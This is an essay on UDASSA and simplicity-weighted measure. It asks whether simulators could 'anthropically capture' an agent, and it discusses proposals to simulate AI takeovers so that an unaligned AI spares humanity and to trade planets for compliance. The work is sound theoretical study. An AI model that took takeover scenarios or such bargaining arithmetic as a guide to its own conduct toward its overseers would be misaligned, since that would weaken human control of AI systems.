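# Can simulators capture an agent that weights worlds by simplicity?

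## How an agent can weight worlds by simplicity, and why that might protect it

Measure-weighted caring is a way for an agent to make decisions when it may exist in many possible worlds or cannot tell which one it is in. The agent gives each possible world, and each moment within it, a weight called its measure. It judges an action by adding up the consequences across all worlds and moments, each multiplied by the measure of the world or moment where it happens. The measures have a finite total, so the sum stays finite even with infinitely many worlds, as long as there is a limit to how good or bad any one outcome can be. In one much-discussed version, simpler worlds and moments, meaning those with shorter descriptions, have greater measure.

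A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate an agent so well that the agent could not distinguish the simulation from an ordinary world. An agent that takes this possibility seriously has some reason to do what the simulators want. Weighting worlds by simplicity might remove most of that reason, because a simulation seems complicated to describe and so would get little weight. But this might fail if simulators can find ways to give their simulations a lot of weight.

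### Capture by counting

The problem is clearest for an agent that ignores simplicity and only counts copies of itself. It treats itself as equally likely to be any copy whose evidence exactly matches its own. If one copy is in the unsimulated world (the one that nobody is computing inside another) and 999 are in simulations, the agent concludes that it is in a simulation with probability 99.9%. The rule doesn't limit how many copies count, so simulators can raise this probability by running another million, paying only for the hardware and power.

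In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested using this on SL4, an early forum for discussing advanced AI. Humanity could resolve to later simulate the hostile AIs it might have built, so that any such AI would have reason to behave well in case it was in a simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it "anthropic capture" (recounted in Matolcsi, 2024, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*). The word "capture" also fits the general case, in which any agent does what hypothetical simulators want because it gives weight to being in their simulation.

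An AI can conclude that it is probably simulated without ever meeting a simulator, just by reasoning that some probably exist. In an example from Matolcsi, humanity keeps control of its AI in half of all branches of history and loses control in the other half. Each time humanity keeps control, it later runs two simulations of a world in which the AI won. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over and gives each takeover equal weight should put the chance that it is simulated at two thirds.

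### Programs, bits and the universal prior

If an agent weights worlds by counting its copies, a copy deep inside a simulation gets the same weight as one in an unsimulated world. The agent could instead base the weights on how much information it takes to describe each copy, which requires a standard way of measuring descriptions.

Computer science supplies a way to weight worlds by simplicity. A program is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a universal machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given the right program. If coin flips determine the bits fed to the machine, the chance of getting a particular program is 1/8 for a three-bit program, 1/1,024 for a ten-bit program, and 2^-n for a program n bits long. Each additional bit halves the chance, so a program twenty bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight.

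The programmer Hal Finney used this to define measure in *Summary of UDASSA*, drawing on work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. The measure of a string of bits is the probability that the machine prints it when the program is random. Every program that prints the string contributes, but the shortest usually contributes most, so the measure is roughly 2^-n, where n is the length of the shortest program. A string of a million zeros has a high measure for its length, since a few dozen bits might be enough for "print 0 a million times". A string of a million coin flips has almost none, because the shortest way to produce it is generally to write it all out. This weighting is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior.

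The total weight stays finite under the convention that no complete program may be the beginning of a longer one. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 follow this convention, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. Kraft's inequality is the theorem that the weights of any set of programs following the convention, even an infinite set, add up to at most 1. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor, but people disagree about whether that is reassuring.

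### From worlds to moments

UDASSA (Universal Distribution plus Absolute Self-Selection Assumption) connects a prior over strings of bits to people. Its basic object is the observer-moment, a slice of someone's experience so short that nothing perceptibly changes within it. A snapshot of a brain at one moment, encoded in some standard format, is a long string of bits, and the universal prior gives that string a measure. Under the self-selection assumption, one should regard one's present moment as a random draw from all moments, and in UDASSA a moment's measure determines its chance of being drawn.

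Wei Dai, a computer engineer, first proposed the view on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano, who later became known for his work on AI alignment, arrived at the same idea independently and posted it in April 2011. Dai replied that this had been his main approach to such questions until he abandoned it for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy without first settling how likely it is to be in a given situation. Christiano then added a note to his post crediting Dai.

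What would the shortest program for a human moment look like? Writing out the brain snapshot bit by bit would take an absurdly long program. Finney strongly suspected that the shortest programs have two parts. The first part generates a whole universe from its laws and starting conditions, and the second part picks the observer out of it. That second part is the pointer. If the laws take L bits and the pointer takes P bits, then

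measure of the moment ≈ 2^-(L + P).

Suppose, for illustration, that the laws of a universe take 200 bits to specify and the pointer to one particular moment takes 300, though nobody knows the real numbers. The moment then has a measure of 2^-500. Every moment's measure is tiny, but only the ratios between measures affect a decision.

The pointer is the unusual part. A more common procedure weights universes by simplicity and then counts every observer within a universe equally. This fails when a universe contains infinitely many copies of the same person, because equal weights on infinitely many things can't add up to 1. Christiano, whom Rice quotes, suggested applying the simplicity weighting directly to experiences, so that a copy in a remote spot gets less weight because its location takes more bits to specify. For example, suppose the copies are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end,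 and a code gives copy 1 a one-bit codeword, copies 2 and 3 three bits each, copies 4 to 7 five bits each, and so on. The groups then weigh 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the infinitely many copies have a total weight of 1.

So there was a reason to adopt the scheme before anyone thought of using it against simulators. But it has the drawback of giving some people more measure than others. Two people on Earth share the laws of physics and differ only in their pointers, so if one pointer is k bits shorter, that person has 2^k times the other's measure. Rice finds this crazy, since both experiences feel equally real to the people having them and one is merely easier to find. A person's measure could even change as they walk through a park.

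Measure can be understood in two ways. Finney treated it as a feature of the world. He assumed only that the universal distribution exists, and held that we should expect to find ourselves in moments with more measure. On this reading, measure is something like a degree of reality, and an agent can be wrong about it as it can about any other fact. On the other reading, measure is how much the agent cares about each world. Such an agent doesn't need to work out whether it is "really" in a simulation. It knows that its choice takes effect in many places, and it gives more weight to the ones with short descriptions. Many people doubt that degrees of reality exist, which is one attraction of treating measure as care.

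The two readings usually recommend the same action, but simulators influence the agent differently under each. If measure is how real a world is, simulators change what the agent should believe about its situation. If measure is how much the agent cares about a world, they influence it without deceiving anyone, by building something whose fate depends on the agent's actions in a place the agent happens to care about.

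### Why a simulated moment might weigh less

Weighting worlds by simplicity might protect the agent because a simulated moment should take more bits to describe than an unsimulated one. To describe an unsimulated moment, a program needs the laws of the universe and a pointer to the observer. To describe a simulated one, it needs the laws of the host universe (where the simulators live), a pointer to the computer, instructions for reading a mind from the computer's circuitry, and a pointer to the right moment within the computation. If the host has the same 200-bit laws as before, and the longer route takes 340 bits where the direct one took 300, the simulated moment has 2^-40 of the unsimulated one's measure, or about one trillionth.

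Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seems to have had something like this in mind in an essay that Matolcsi quotes. Soares granted that some of his copies across the multiverse are in simulations, so to some degree he is too, but called this "Likely quite a small degree, compared to raw physics." He did not give the argument there, and it came out later in the comments under Matolcsi's essay.

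A commenter called dxu first spelled out the argument. An ideal reasoner that uses the universal prior explains its observations with programs that reproduce them, and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs generate our universe and select a spot in it. Others generate the universe, select a civilisation that runs simulations, and then select one of the simulations. The extra step makes the second kind longer, so it gets less weight. dxu argued that adding up the weights of many simulations would not make up for this, because simulators come late in history. If quantum mechanics keeps splitting history into branches, there are exponentially more branches to choose among by then, and most contain no simulators, or none running this particular simulation.

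Matolcsi did not accept that a simulated AI needs a longer pointer than an unsimulated one. For an unsimulated AI on Earth, the pointer must specify the branch of history, the planet, and the time and place on it. For a simulated AI, it must specify the branch, the planet where the server stands, and the time and place on the simulated Earth, which seemed to him equally long. If running on a computer is what makes the difference, simulators could instead let life evolve on a real, distant planet and watch from space as it builds its AI. It is hard to see why the universal prior should favour Earth over that planet.

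Soares then attributed the extra bits to the choice of which AI to simulate. Simulators who make up AIs have an enormous range to choose from, say 2^N possibilities, and only a few would match an AI that physics produces. Singling out a match takes about N bits. He later withdrew much of this argument after a private discussion with Matolcsi, because simulators could instead look for species in their own region that are about to build a dangerous AI and use those as their sample. Months afterwards, dxu still objected that most of what simulators might run would look nothing like physical reality.

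Of the two positions, Matolcsi's reply seems to me­asure up better against the definition of a pointer, because a pointer has to find its target in a huge universe whether or not the target is a computer. What counts is the difference in total length:

measure of a simulated copy ÷ measure of an unsimulated copy ≈ 2^-d,

where d is the number of extra bits in the simulated copy's full description, laws and pointer together. The protective claim amounts to saying that d is positive and fairly large. Nesting by itself does not guarantee this. A host universe with shorter laws brings d down, and so does a computer that is unusually easy to find.

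Sometimes d is large. Rice discusses a thought experiment by Andy Drucker, a computer scientist, that relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose someone runs an encrypted brain simulation and hides the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer appears to be processing meaningless data. Under UDASSA the mind still has some measure, since a program can find the key and use it to read the mind, but the program needs enough bits to locate both. If locating the key takes another 40 bits, the mind keeps only about a trillionth of the measure it would otherwise have had. Simulators who want their copies to have substantial measure will therefore leave them easy to read.

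### The ceiling on what simulators can command

Whatever the value of d, simulators can shift measure around inside their universe but cannot increase its total. Pointers obey the same convention as other programs, so the weights of all the pointers into one universe add up to at most 1. Multiplying that sum by the weight of the universe's laws shows that everything in the universe, including every simulation anyone in it ever runs, has a combined measure of at most 2^-L.

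Suppose a small universe has 1,024 places, each with a ten-bit address. One place holds a certain mind and the others hold rocks, so the mind has 1/1,024 of the universe's measure. If simulators turn 1,000 of the rocks into computers that run the same mind, its share rises to 1,001/1,024. This agrees with Finney's view that more exact copies of a mind mean more measure. But all the added measure comes from places that held rocks, so even if the simulators converted every rock, the mind's measure could not exceed that of the whole universe.

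Copying does not always gain even that much. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. Counting the three possible wakings equally gives heads a probability of 1/3. But Rice points out that one bit could specify heads or tails, and after tails a second bit could specify which waking. The heads waking then has measure 1/2 and the tails wakings have 1/4 each, so heads has a probability of 1/2. The extra waking splits the measure of tails without increasing it. Rice is unsure which set of descriptions UDASSA favours, and the answer matters a lot to anyone planning to run many copies.

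How much protection does the ceiling give? Less than one might hope. The agent's unsimulated moment does not have its whole universe's measure behind it. In the running example it has 2^-500, while simulators in a universe with equally simple laws are working under a ceiling of 2^-200. There is a factor of 2^300 between the two, and simulators who could direct even a sliver of their universe's measure to their copies would swamp the original. The ceiling settles the matter only where the host universe is so complicated that its laws alone take more bits than the agent's moment takes altogether. With laws of 600 bits, everything in the host together weighs less than that one moment by a factor of 2^100. (The limit holds for one universe at a time, and many complicated universes could still add up.)

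### When the agent gives in

Having a lot of measure is not yet the same as getting one's way. The agent's copies cannot tell which of them are in simulations, so whatever one of them decides, all of them decide. Suppose the simulators want a certain action, and reward it. Complying brings a gain in the simulations and a loss in the unsimulated world, where there is nobody to do the rewarding. The agent complies when

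(measure of simulated copies × gain from complying there) > (measure of unsimulated copies × loss from complying there).

We can call this the yielding condition. The stakes, meaning the gain and the loss, can outweigh the measure in either direction. For example, an agent with 999 times as much measure in simulations as outside is practically certain that it is simulated. But if complying would gain it 100 units of value in a simulation and lose it a million outside, it refuses, because the weighted gain is 99,900 and the weighted loss is 1,000,000. If the unsimulated copies instead have 999 times as much measure, the agent is practically certain that it is not simulated. It still complies if the gain is 5,000 and the loss is 1, because the weighted loss is only 999.

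Matolcsi proposes terms of this kind, under which the AI leaves Earth to the humans and so loses one planet if its world is unsimulated. If it is in a simulation, the simulators give it ten planets in their own universe. An AI that treats measure as probability should accept if its simulated copies have more than a tenth of the measure of its unsimulated ones, which means it puts the chance of being simulated above 1/11.

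Extra bits change that sum quickly. If there are again two simulations for every real takeover, and each simulated copy takes d more bits to describe than a real one, the simulated side of the condition is 2 × 2^-d × 10, against 1 on the other side. That is 1.25 when d = 4, so the AI complies, but 0.625 when d = 5, so it takes the planet. The simulators can make it comply again by offering twenty planets, but every further bit doubles the number they have to offer, and at fifty extra bits they would need more than 560 trillion planets in exchange for one.

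An agent that treats measure as care has to weight a reward by the measure of the place where the reward occurs. If the reward is a long and pleasant life inside the simulation, the simulated copy receives it, so that copy's measure is the right one to use. If the reward is ten real planets, they are in the host universe, and their weight does not depend on how hard it is to describe the simulated AI that earned them. In his exchange with Matolcsi, Soares made the related point that an AI that cares about the outside world has no interest in how many of its copies are in simulations. For an AI like that, extra bits in the simulated copy's description give no protection against an offer of real planets.

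## Running more copies, or the same copy on bigger hardware

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, mentions two ways for simulators to give an agent's copies more measure. They can run a simulation in a place that is easy to specify, or run many copies of it in random places, which requires only hardware.

### The price of a bit

Each copy of an agent's moment has its own pointer and so adds to the moment's measure. If N copies sit at ordinary places in one universe, and each has a pointer P bits long, then

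joint weight of the pointers = N × 2^-P = 2^-(P − log₂N).

Here log₂N is the number of doublings from 1 to N. Doubling the number of copies therefore has the same effect on total weight as shortening a lone copy's pointer by one bit. With 200-bit pointers, 2^30 copies (a little over a billion) have a total weight of 2^-170, the same as a single copy with a 170-bit pointer.

A large gap in description length takes a huge number of copies to close. If a simulated copy takes 40 more bits to describe than an unsimulated one, simulators need about 1.1 trillion copies to make up the difference. A gap of 300 bits would take about 2 × 10^90 copies, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe.

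All of this assumes that a pointer works like an address. The forum post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* instead assumes that it takes an extra bit to say which copy you are, so copying gains nothing. Rice's answer of 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty rests on the same assumption. A commenter on the post pointed out that either assumption can be right, depending on how the shortest program locates you.

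In a universe containing one human and an enormous number of paperclips, a short program could find the human by searching for a place with more hydrogen than iron. If the search takes 20 bits, the human's pointer weighs 2^-20. If someone duplicates the human, the search returns two results and the program needs a 21st bit to choose between them. Each copy then weighs 2^-21, so the total weight is unchanged. In a universe crowded with interesting things, the shortest pointer is more likely to be a set of coordinates. Every place already has its own coordinates, so putting a copy in a second place adds weight without making the first copy's coordinates any longer. Simulators who scatter copies across random places are relying on coordinates being the shortest pointers.

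*Solomonoff induction and sleeping beauty* argues that copies count in full even when programs describe them by their features. Suppose Sleeping Beauty's one waking after heads is on Monday, and her two after tails are on Monday and Tuesday. "Heads" alone picks out one waking, and "Tuesday" alone picks out another. Picking out the Monday waking after tails takes two facts, which halves its weight, but a program can give those facts in either order, which doubles the weight back. All three wakings then weigh the same, so heads gets probability 1/3.

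The post acknowledges that it has no proof for larger numbers of observers, and it overstates the effect of the extra waking even in this small case. A program needs one bit to specify whether the coin or the day comes first, and the other two wakings also have longer descriptions that the argument leaves out. Summing over all the descriptions under that code gives 3/8 to the heads waking, 3/8 to the Tuesday waking and 1/4 to the Monday waking after tails. The extra waking therefore raises the weight of tails from 1/2 to 5/8, which is less than the 2/3 that counting each waking equally would give.

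### Bigger and slower computers

Simulators could build one computer a thousand times as big instead of a thousand small ones. Finney says in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that a universe's contribution to the measure of a moment depends on the universe's own measure and on the fraction of its resources involved in that moment, which is larger when the computer is bigger.

A copy on bigger hardware gets more measure because a larger region takes fewer bits to locate. The visible universe has room for about 2^277 human brains, so picking out one brain-sized region takes about 277 bits. A region a thousand times larger takes about ten bits fewer. Running the computer a thousand times more slowly saves about ten more bits, because each moment lasts a thousand times as long. By this reckoning, one copy on a machine that much larger and slower has about as much measure as a million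 ordinary copies. Someone who moved their mind onto a chip a thousand times smaller and a thousand times faster would keep about a millionth of their measure. If measure is the chance of finding yourself somewhere, that looks a lot like a large risk of dying.

One attraction of this view is that it answers a puzzle about splitting computers, which Christiano used to support UDASSA. Suppose a computer two atoms thick is running a mind, and someone slices it into two working computers, each one atom thick. It is hard to say when during the slicing one mind becomes two. Under UDASSA, nothing important happens at that point. Before the cut, one description points to each layer, and afterwards one description points to each computer, so the total measure stays the same, and doubling a computer's thickness adds as much measure as running a second copy.

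Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, reaches a graded view by a different argument. He argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences between them. But he thinks the number of identical experiences can be fractional when a computer has unreliable parts or does only some of its work in parallel.

The result about thickness is still odd. A simulated person should apparently give up a lot to move onto thicker wires, even though they would never notice a difference. Accepting this result avoids vagueness about when one mind becomes two, but that may not be reason enough, since philosophers accept vagueness about plenty of other things that matter.

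A more serious problem is that we hardly know which programs are shortest. The saving of ten bits assumes a program that gives the address of a region of space. A program that goes through a list of computers would give each one the same weight however thick its wires were. One that picks at random among everyone in the agent's exact situation would give the group the same total weight whether it had one member or a billion. Which program is shortest also depends on the choice of universal machine. With this much uncertainty, it is easy to think of a program that gives the answer one hoped for and assume that it is the shortest.

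Simulators also have to deal with this uncertainty, because their scheme works only through the agent's own weighting. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that pointers address regions of space and that they list computers. A machine a thousand times as thick then counts on average as about 500 thin ones, so the simulators have wasted half of their material. Separate copies are safer than thick wires because they count under both possibilities.

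### Copying for ten seconds

Running all this hardware only briefly would take fewer resources. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a puzzle about whether a short burst of copying is enough. You are a computer program, and you buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You arrange that, if you win, your computer will make a trillion copies of you, wake them for ten seconds so that they see the result, and merge them back into one. If every copy counts equally, the winners' weight during those ten seconds is 10^-9 × 10^12 = 1,000, compared with almost exactly 1 for losing, so you should be 99.9% sure that you are about to see yourself win.

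Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept any of the ways out. You could agree that brief copying steers what you will experience, deny that there is any fact about which future person you will be, or deny that extra copies add weight. Bostrom suggested to him that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, since anyone who sees a win at five seconds will still have won at fifteen.

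Under UDASSA, Bostrom's answer is the natural one, because each moment gets its measure from its own description, and nothing carries that measure forward to the next moment. Copying raises the joint measure of the trillion winning moments at five seconds, but the measure falls again when the copies merge, so the one winning moment at fifteen seconds has a small measure.

Finney (2005), in *RE: Copies Count*, had raised a similar question about teleportation. If one copy of you is about to wake in Washington and one in Moscow, you should expect even odds of waking in either city. Finney asked whether those odds should change if someone is going to multiply one of the copies an hour later. Under UDASSA, the odds at the moment of waking stay even, because only moments after the copying get the extra weight.

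Simulators may need only a brief burst of copies, because the agent makes its decision at one particular time. Suppose they run a trillion copies for ten seconds while the agent decides, then merge them and reward the one that remains. An agent that treats measure as probability may conclude that it is almost certainly one of the trillion, and comply. If the agent instead treats measure as how much to care, the burst gives it no extra reason to comply, because the reward goes to a single copy with ordinary measure. One reply to *The Anthropic Trilemma* makes much the same point about the lottery, that winners benefit from spending the money and any extra happiness among the copies is lost when the copies disappear. According to another reply, a creature that routinely split and merged would still bet on the lottery at the standard odds, because splitting and merging gives it no information.

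Getting rid of copies can also make an agent inconsistent. In a game from *Down with Solomonoff Induction*, a coin decides whether a powerful being duplicates you. If it does, it later shoots one of the two, and everyone knows beforehand which one that will be. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for being uncopied and 1/4 for being each copy. After the shooting it goes back to 1/2 for being uncopied and 1/2 for being the survivor, since it no longer needs a bit to say which copy it is. It plays for chocolate bars:

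| Deal | Uncopied | Copy that survives | Copy that dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Before the shooting | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| After the shooting | −2 | +2.1 | no longer there |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Each deal looks good when the agent accepts it, yet no version of the agent gains and two lose. A commenter replied that being alive is ordinary evidence and should raise the agent's probability of being uncopied to 2/3. The agent would then turn down the last deal, because it would have a 2/3 chance of losing 2 bars and only a 1/3 chance of gaining 2.1. I see no reason in the setup to treat the dead copy as if it had never needed a description.

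 It still exists in the universe's history, so a program that follows either copy from the beginning has to tell the two apart.

Quantum branching avoids the lottery puzzle. Yudkowsky notes that if a quantum process splits you into a trillion branches and then merges them, their total measure stays the same throughout. He could not see how to write a similar rule for computers, where the number of processors can go up and down. The ceiling under UDASSA fixes only the whole universe's total, so copying can still raise one mind's share of it.

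Another possible rule divides a person's measure every time someone copies them. Miller and Turchin point out that the order of copying then matters. Ten copies made at once get a tenth each, but if each new copy is made from the one before, the last gets only 1/1,024. Under this rule, simulators couldn't increase the total measure by making more copies. In UDASSA, a moment's weight depends only on its description, so the order of copying matters only if it changes the length of a pointer.

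### Whether the second chocolate counts

So far, every copy has counted in full. But eating a chocolate twice, with no memory of the first time, may not be worth twice as much as eating it once. Matolcsi uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how much this matters. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 is below p. The value of p at which she is indifferent between the two serves as her probability of heads.

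Betting on heads gives her one chocolate half the time, which is worth 1/2. If two identical experiences count double, the random number gives her p chocolates on average after heads and 2p after tails. She is indifferent when

1/2 = (1/2)p + (1/2)(2p), so p = 1/3.

If two identical experiences count only once, all that matters after tails is whether she gets a chocolate at least once. The chance of missing out both times is (1 − p)². She is now indifferent when

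1/2 = (1/2)p + (1/2)(1 − (1 − p)²).

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Matolcsi's intuition is that the second chocolate adds something but less than the first, which puts the answer between the two. The coin is the same throughout, and the answer changes only with the value placed on a repeated experience.

The second calculation depends on drawing a new random number at each waking. If both wakings shared one draw, an agent that counts duplicates once would be indifferent at 1/2. Exact copies in a simulation are closer to this shared-draw case, since they all make the same choice and get the same reward. An agent that counts identical experiences once would count a million such copies no more than one.

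Counting duplicates once would stop the plainest version of the scheme, but simulators could get around it by giving each copy a slightly different reward. Yudkowsky describes a similar trick for the lottery, in which each copy sees a slightly different scene and forgets the detail before the merge. Counting duplicates once also has an awkward consequence if the universe is so large that every possible experience already happens somewhere. Nobody could then change the total value by causing a good experience or preventing a bad one.

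Simulators can't influence an agent just by running more copies of it if the agent cares about neither the number of copies nor what they feel. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai imagines guessing whether a "0" came up. UDASSA's self-selection assumption gives a probability of 0.91 that it did, but guessing "no" would provide for Dai's surviving family in nine times as many universes as guessing "yes". Dai would guess "no", because the number of copies of the guesser in each universe makes no difference to the family.

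Philosophers still disagree about the probability that Sleeping Beauty should give to heads. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) offers a new argument against 1/2, based on what Beauty should believe while dreaming. But the disagreement may not matter for predicting what an agent will do. Armstrong (2011) argues that a few principles settle the different versions of the puzzle once the decision is fully specified. To know whether copies will sway an agent, simulators need to know what it values and how it weighs duplicates.

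### Paying for numbers

Even when copies count in full, their total measure grows only in proportion to the computing that simulators use. Suppose each simulated copy takes 20 more bits to describe than the unsimulated one, and complying would gain the agent as much in a simulation as it would lose outside. Simulators then need just over a million copies to make the agent comply. If it would lose a thousand times as much outside, they need about a billion. Copies beyond the number needed are wasted, because the agent already complies. Copies that take little computing because they contain little may also leave the agent little to gain.

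A civilisation with vast resources might be able to do this. Matolcsi compares simulations with what he calls a species' crucial millennium, when it either spreads to many planets or dies. He argues that simulations easily outweigh the real instances if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating such minds.

Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and a thousand years is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's life, so one planet's crucial millennium gets about 5 × 10^-17 of a star's lifetime output. If a civilisation harvests a hundred billion stars, a billionth of a billionth of their total lifetime output is 10^-7 of one star's, or about two billion times what the planet gets in that millennium. Matolcsi allows that the real millennium might have an unusually short description, but he doubts this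 would reverse the result.

A factor of two billion offsets only about 31 bits, however. If simulated moments take 40 more bits to describe than real ones, the same resources give them only about 1/500 of the real millennium's measure. Simulators who rely only on running more copies need about a billion to make up the first thirty bits, and a billion times as many to make up the next thirty.

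## Making a place easy to describe

Simulators who cannot run that many copies can instead try to shorten the pointer to a single copy. Cutting a pointer from 200 bits to 60 multiplies a moment's measure by 2^140, or about 10^42. Achieving the same increase by copying would take at least a billion billion copies for every star in the visible universe.

*What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (Nelson, 2007) reports an early version of this idea from Yudkowsky, in which a believer in UDASSA spends resources building a unique arrow that points at them, so that a search program can find them more easily. Another member of the mailing list wondered who reads the arrow. Nobody has to, because a program can generate the universe, scan it for the arrow's shape, and print whatever brain lies at the tip.

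Nelson had hoped that UDASSA might answer the argument that we probably live in a simulation, since one simulation is hard to pick out of a galactic empire full of computers. But simulators could make theirs easy to pick out by building an arrow that points at their computer.

### The largest obelisk

In 2026 Matolcsi described a larger version of the arrow, inspired by a comment from the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Vivek Hebbar. Humanity learns that the universe is huge and full of aliens with different values, so humanity has only a tiny share of the measure by default. It builds a golden obelisk bigger than any other civilization's and holds a party around it. The party's location now has a short description, "next to the largest golden obelisk", so the party counts for far more than it would have elsewhere.

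Suppose the party's coordinates take 200 bits. Describing the largest golden obelisk might take 40, and another 20 could pick out one of about a million spots and moments near it, for a total of 60. But 40 bits may be far too few, because a program that generates a universe works with particles and would have to define gold, a shape and a size in those terms. If that took 180 bits, the total would be 200 again and using the obelisk would save nothing. The program also needs a stopping point, such as the first trillion years, or it might search forever for a larger obelisk. Matolcsi treats obelisks as a joke example. He thinks a real civilization would more likely run a computation that is simple to describe but takes a great deal of computing power, such as working out the late digits of a number like pi.

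The 40-bit search has a weight of 2^-40 whether or not anyone builds anything. Without obelisks, that weight is wasted on dead matter, and the first obelisk shifts it to living people. After that, whoever builds a bigger obelisk takes the weight from the previous builder. Matolcsi therefore expects the competition to do some good at first but to become essentially zero-sum quite quickly.

### What the race costs

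An obelisk only needs to be slightly larger than the next largest to win, so the size needed depends on the rivals. Two civilizations can keep overtaking each other until both have turned almost everything they own into gold. The prize stays at 2^-40 however much the winning obelisk weighs.

Dai replied to Nelson that a believer in UDASSA should want an arrow, other things being equal, but might have better uses for the resources. Dai was also unsure how much measure the arrow would add. Whether such a race is worth entering depends on how much measure a civilization already has. Suppose a program uses 10 bits to choose plain coordinates and 190 for the coordinates themselves, so that all places together have a weight of 2^-10 by this route. A civilization that owns a millionth of the universe then has about 2^-30, which is a thousand times the obelisk's 2^-40, so it should use at most about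 a thousandth of its resources to win. A civilization that owns a billionth of a billionth has only about 2^-70, so the obelisk would add a billion times the measure it already has. This is closer to the case Matolcsi describes, of a small civilization in a crowded universe.

A civilization that fails to build the largest obelisk still gets some measure, because "the second-largest obelisk" is also a short description. Under the code given earlier for numbered copies, the second-largest obelisk has a quarter of the largest one's measure, and the thousandth-largest has about 1/260,000 of it. Civilizations still have a reason to move up the ranking, and each one that does pushes others down.

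Matolcsi thinks agreements could reduce the waste, even between civilizations that never meet. One way is evidential cooperation in large worlds, where a civilization treats its own restraint as evidence that others who reason alike will also hold back. The civilizations might agree not to race at full speed, or to build one very big obelisk together. Suppose a thousand civilizations own 100 planets each and would each use up 90 of them in an unrestrained race. If each gives one planet to a shared obelisk instead, they save 89,000 planets. A pointer then needs about ten more bits to specify one civilization's party, so each civilization gets about a thousandth of the prize.

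A shared obelisk contains 1,000 planets' worth of material, so eleven defectors would have to pool everything they own to build a larger one. But civilizations too far apart to ship gold to each other can only promise to keep their own obelisks small. A single cheat can then build the largest one, and the smaller the others keep theirs, the less material the cheat needs.

Matolcsi expects that some civilizations would still defect and that a significant share of resources would go into the race. He also thinks people tend to overestimate how many others their decisions are correlated with. A civilization's decision to hold back for this kind of reason is evidence only about others who reason the same way. The likely defectors are civilizations that accept the weighting, and so want the prize, but do not see their own restraint as evidence that others will hold back.

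### Giving a world measure by writing it down

In Matolcsi's other thought experiment, also inspired by the comment from Greenblatt and Hebbar, nobody has to run a simulation. The people of a universe with simple laws are unhappy with it, because usable energy will run out and nobody can live forever. Their mathematicians work out the rules of a better world with endless time and resources. They add uploaded copies of the people who want to live there, which gives them a program for the whole world. The program never ends, so no computer in their universe could finish running it. Instead, they print it out and spread copies of the text across the galaxies.

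Before the printing, the new world has almost no measure, because a program for it must spell out every uploaded brain. Suppose this takes 10^16 bits. After the printing, a 280-bit program is enough: 200 bits to generate the old universe, 60 to find the text and 20 to run it. If locating a moment in the new world takes another 100 bits, that moment has a measure of 2^-380. An ordinary moment in the old universe takes 200 bits for the universe and 200 to locate the moment, so its measure is 2^-400, about a millionth as much.

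Living forever still brings only limited measure. By this route, all the moments in the new world share a weight of 2^-280, which is part of the old universe's weight of 2^-200.

Covering galaxies with text takes a lot of resources, and each doubling of the number of copies saves only one bit. But "the most common piece of text" is also a short description, and a text fits it with just one more copy than any other text. Matolcsi adds that it would help to inscribe the program on the golden obelisk. At a million atoms per bit, 10^16 bits would fit on about three grams of gold, so a civilization that already has the obelisk can give the new world measure with almost no extra resources. The uploaded copies gain from this, while the people who did the printing stay where they are and whoever had the most common text before loses out.

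The idea partly comes from Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, in which Paul Durham commissions the seed of a living world too large for all the computers on Earth to run. The novel draws on the Dust Theory, which holds that a mind exists wherever scattered bits of matter match its successive states. Egan writes in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, that he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds, but he thinks our universe is far too orderly for the theory to be true. If every such pattern counted as a mind, minds in chaotic surroundings would outnumber minds in lawful ones by billions to one.

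Weighting by simplicity answers that objection, because picking the right atoms out of a dust cloud takes so many bits that minds in the dust have practically no measure. Under UDASSA, writing down a complicated world can also give it a short description. Writing it down would change nothing under the Dust Theory, where every pattern in the dust already counts equally.

Simulators could use the same trick on an agent. They could write a program in which a copy of the agent makes its decision and then gets a reward, inscribe it in a conspicuous place, and never run it. If written worlds count, this would take a landmark, a few grams of gold, and almost no computing.

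### Landmarks near the agent

An agent in an unsimulated world may also live near something conspicuous. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi mentions a friend who believed in UDASSA and thought our souls must have benefited greatly when humanity made the hottest object in the known universe. A commenter replied that natural processes still reach higher energies. The Large Hadron Collider works at around 10^13 electronvolts, while the Auger observatory studies cosmic particles with energies of 10^18 electronvolts and above. Another commenter pointed out that people who lived shortly before the object was made would also have had any extra measure, because a program can count backwards from a landmark as easily as forwards.

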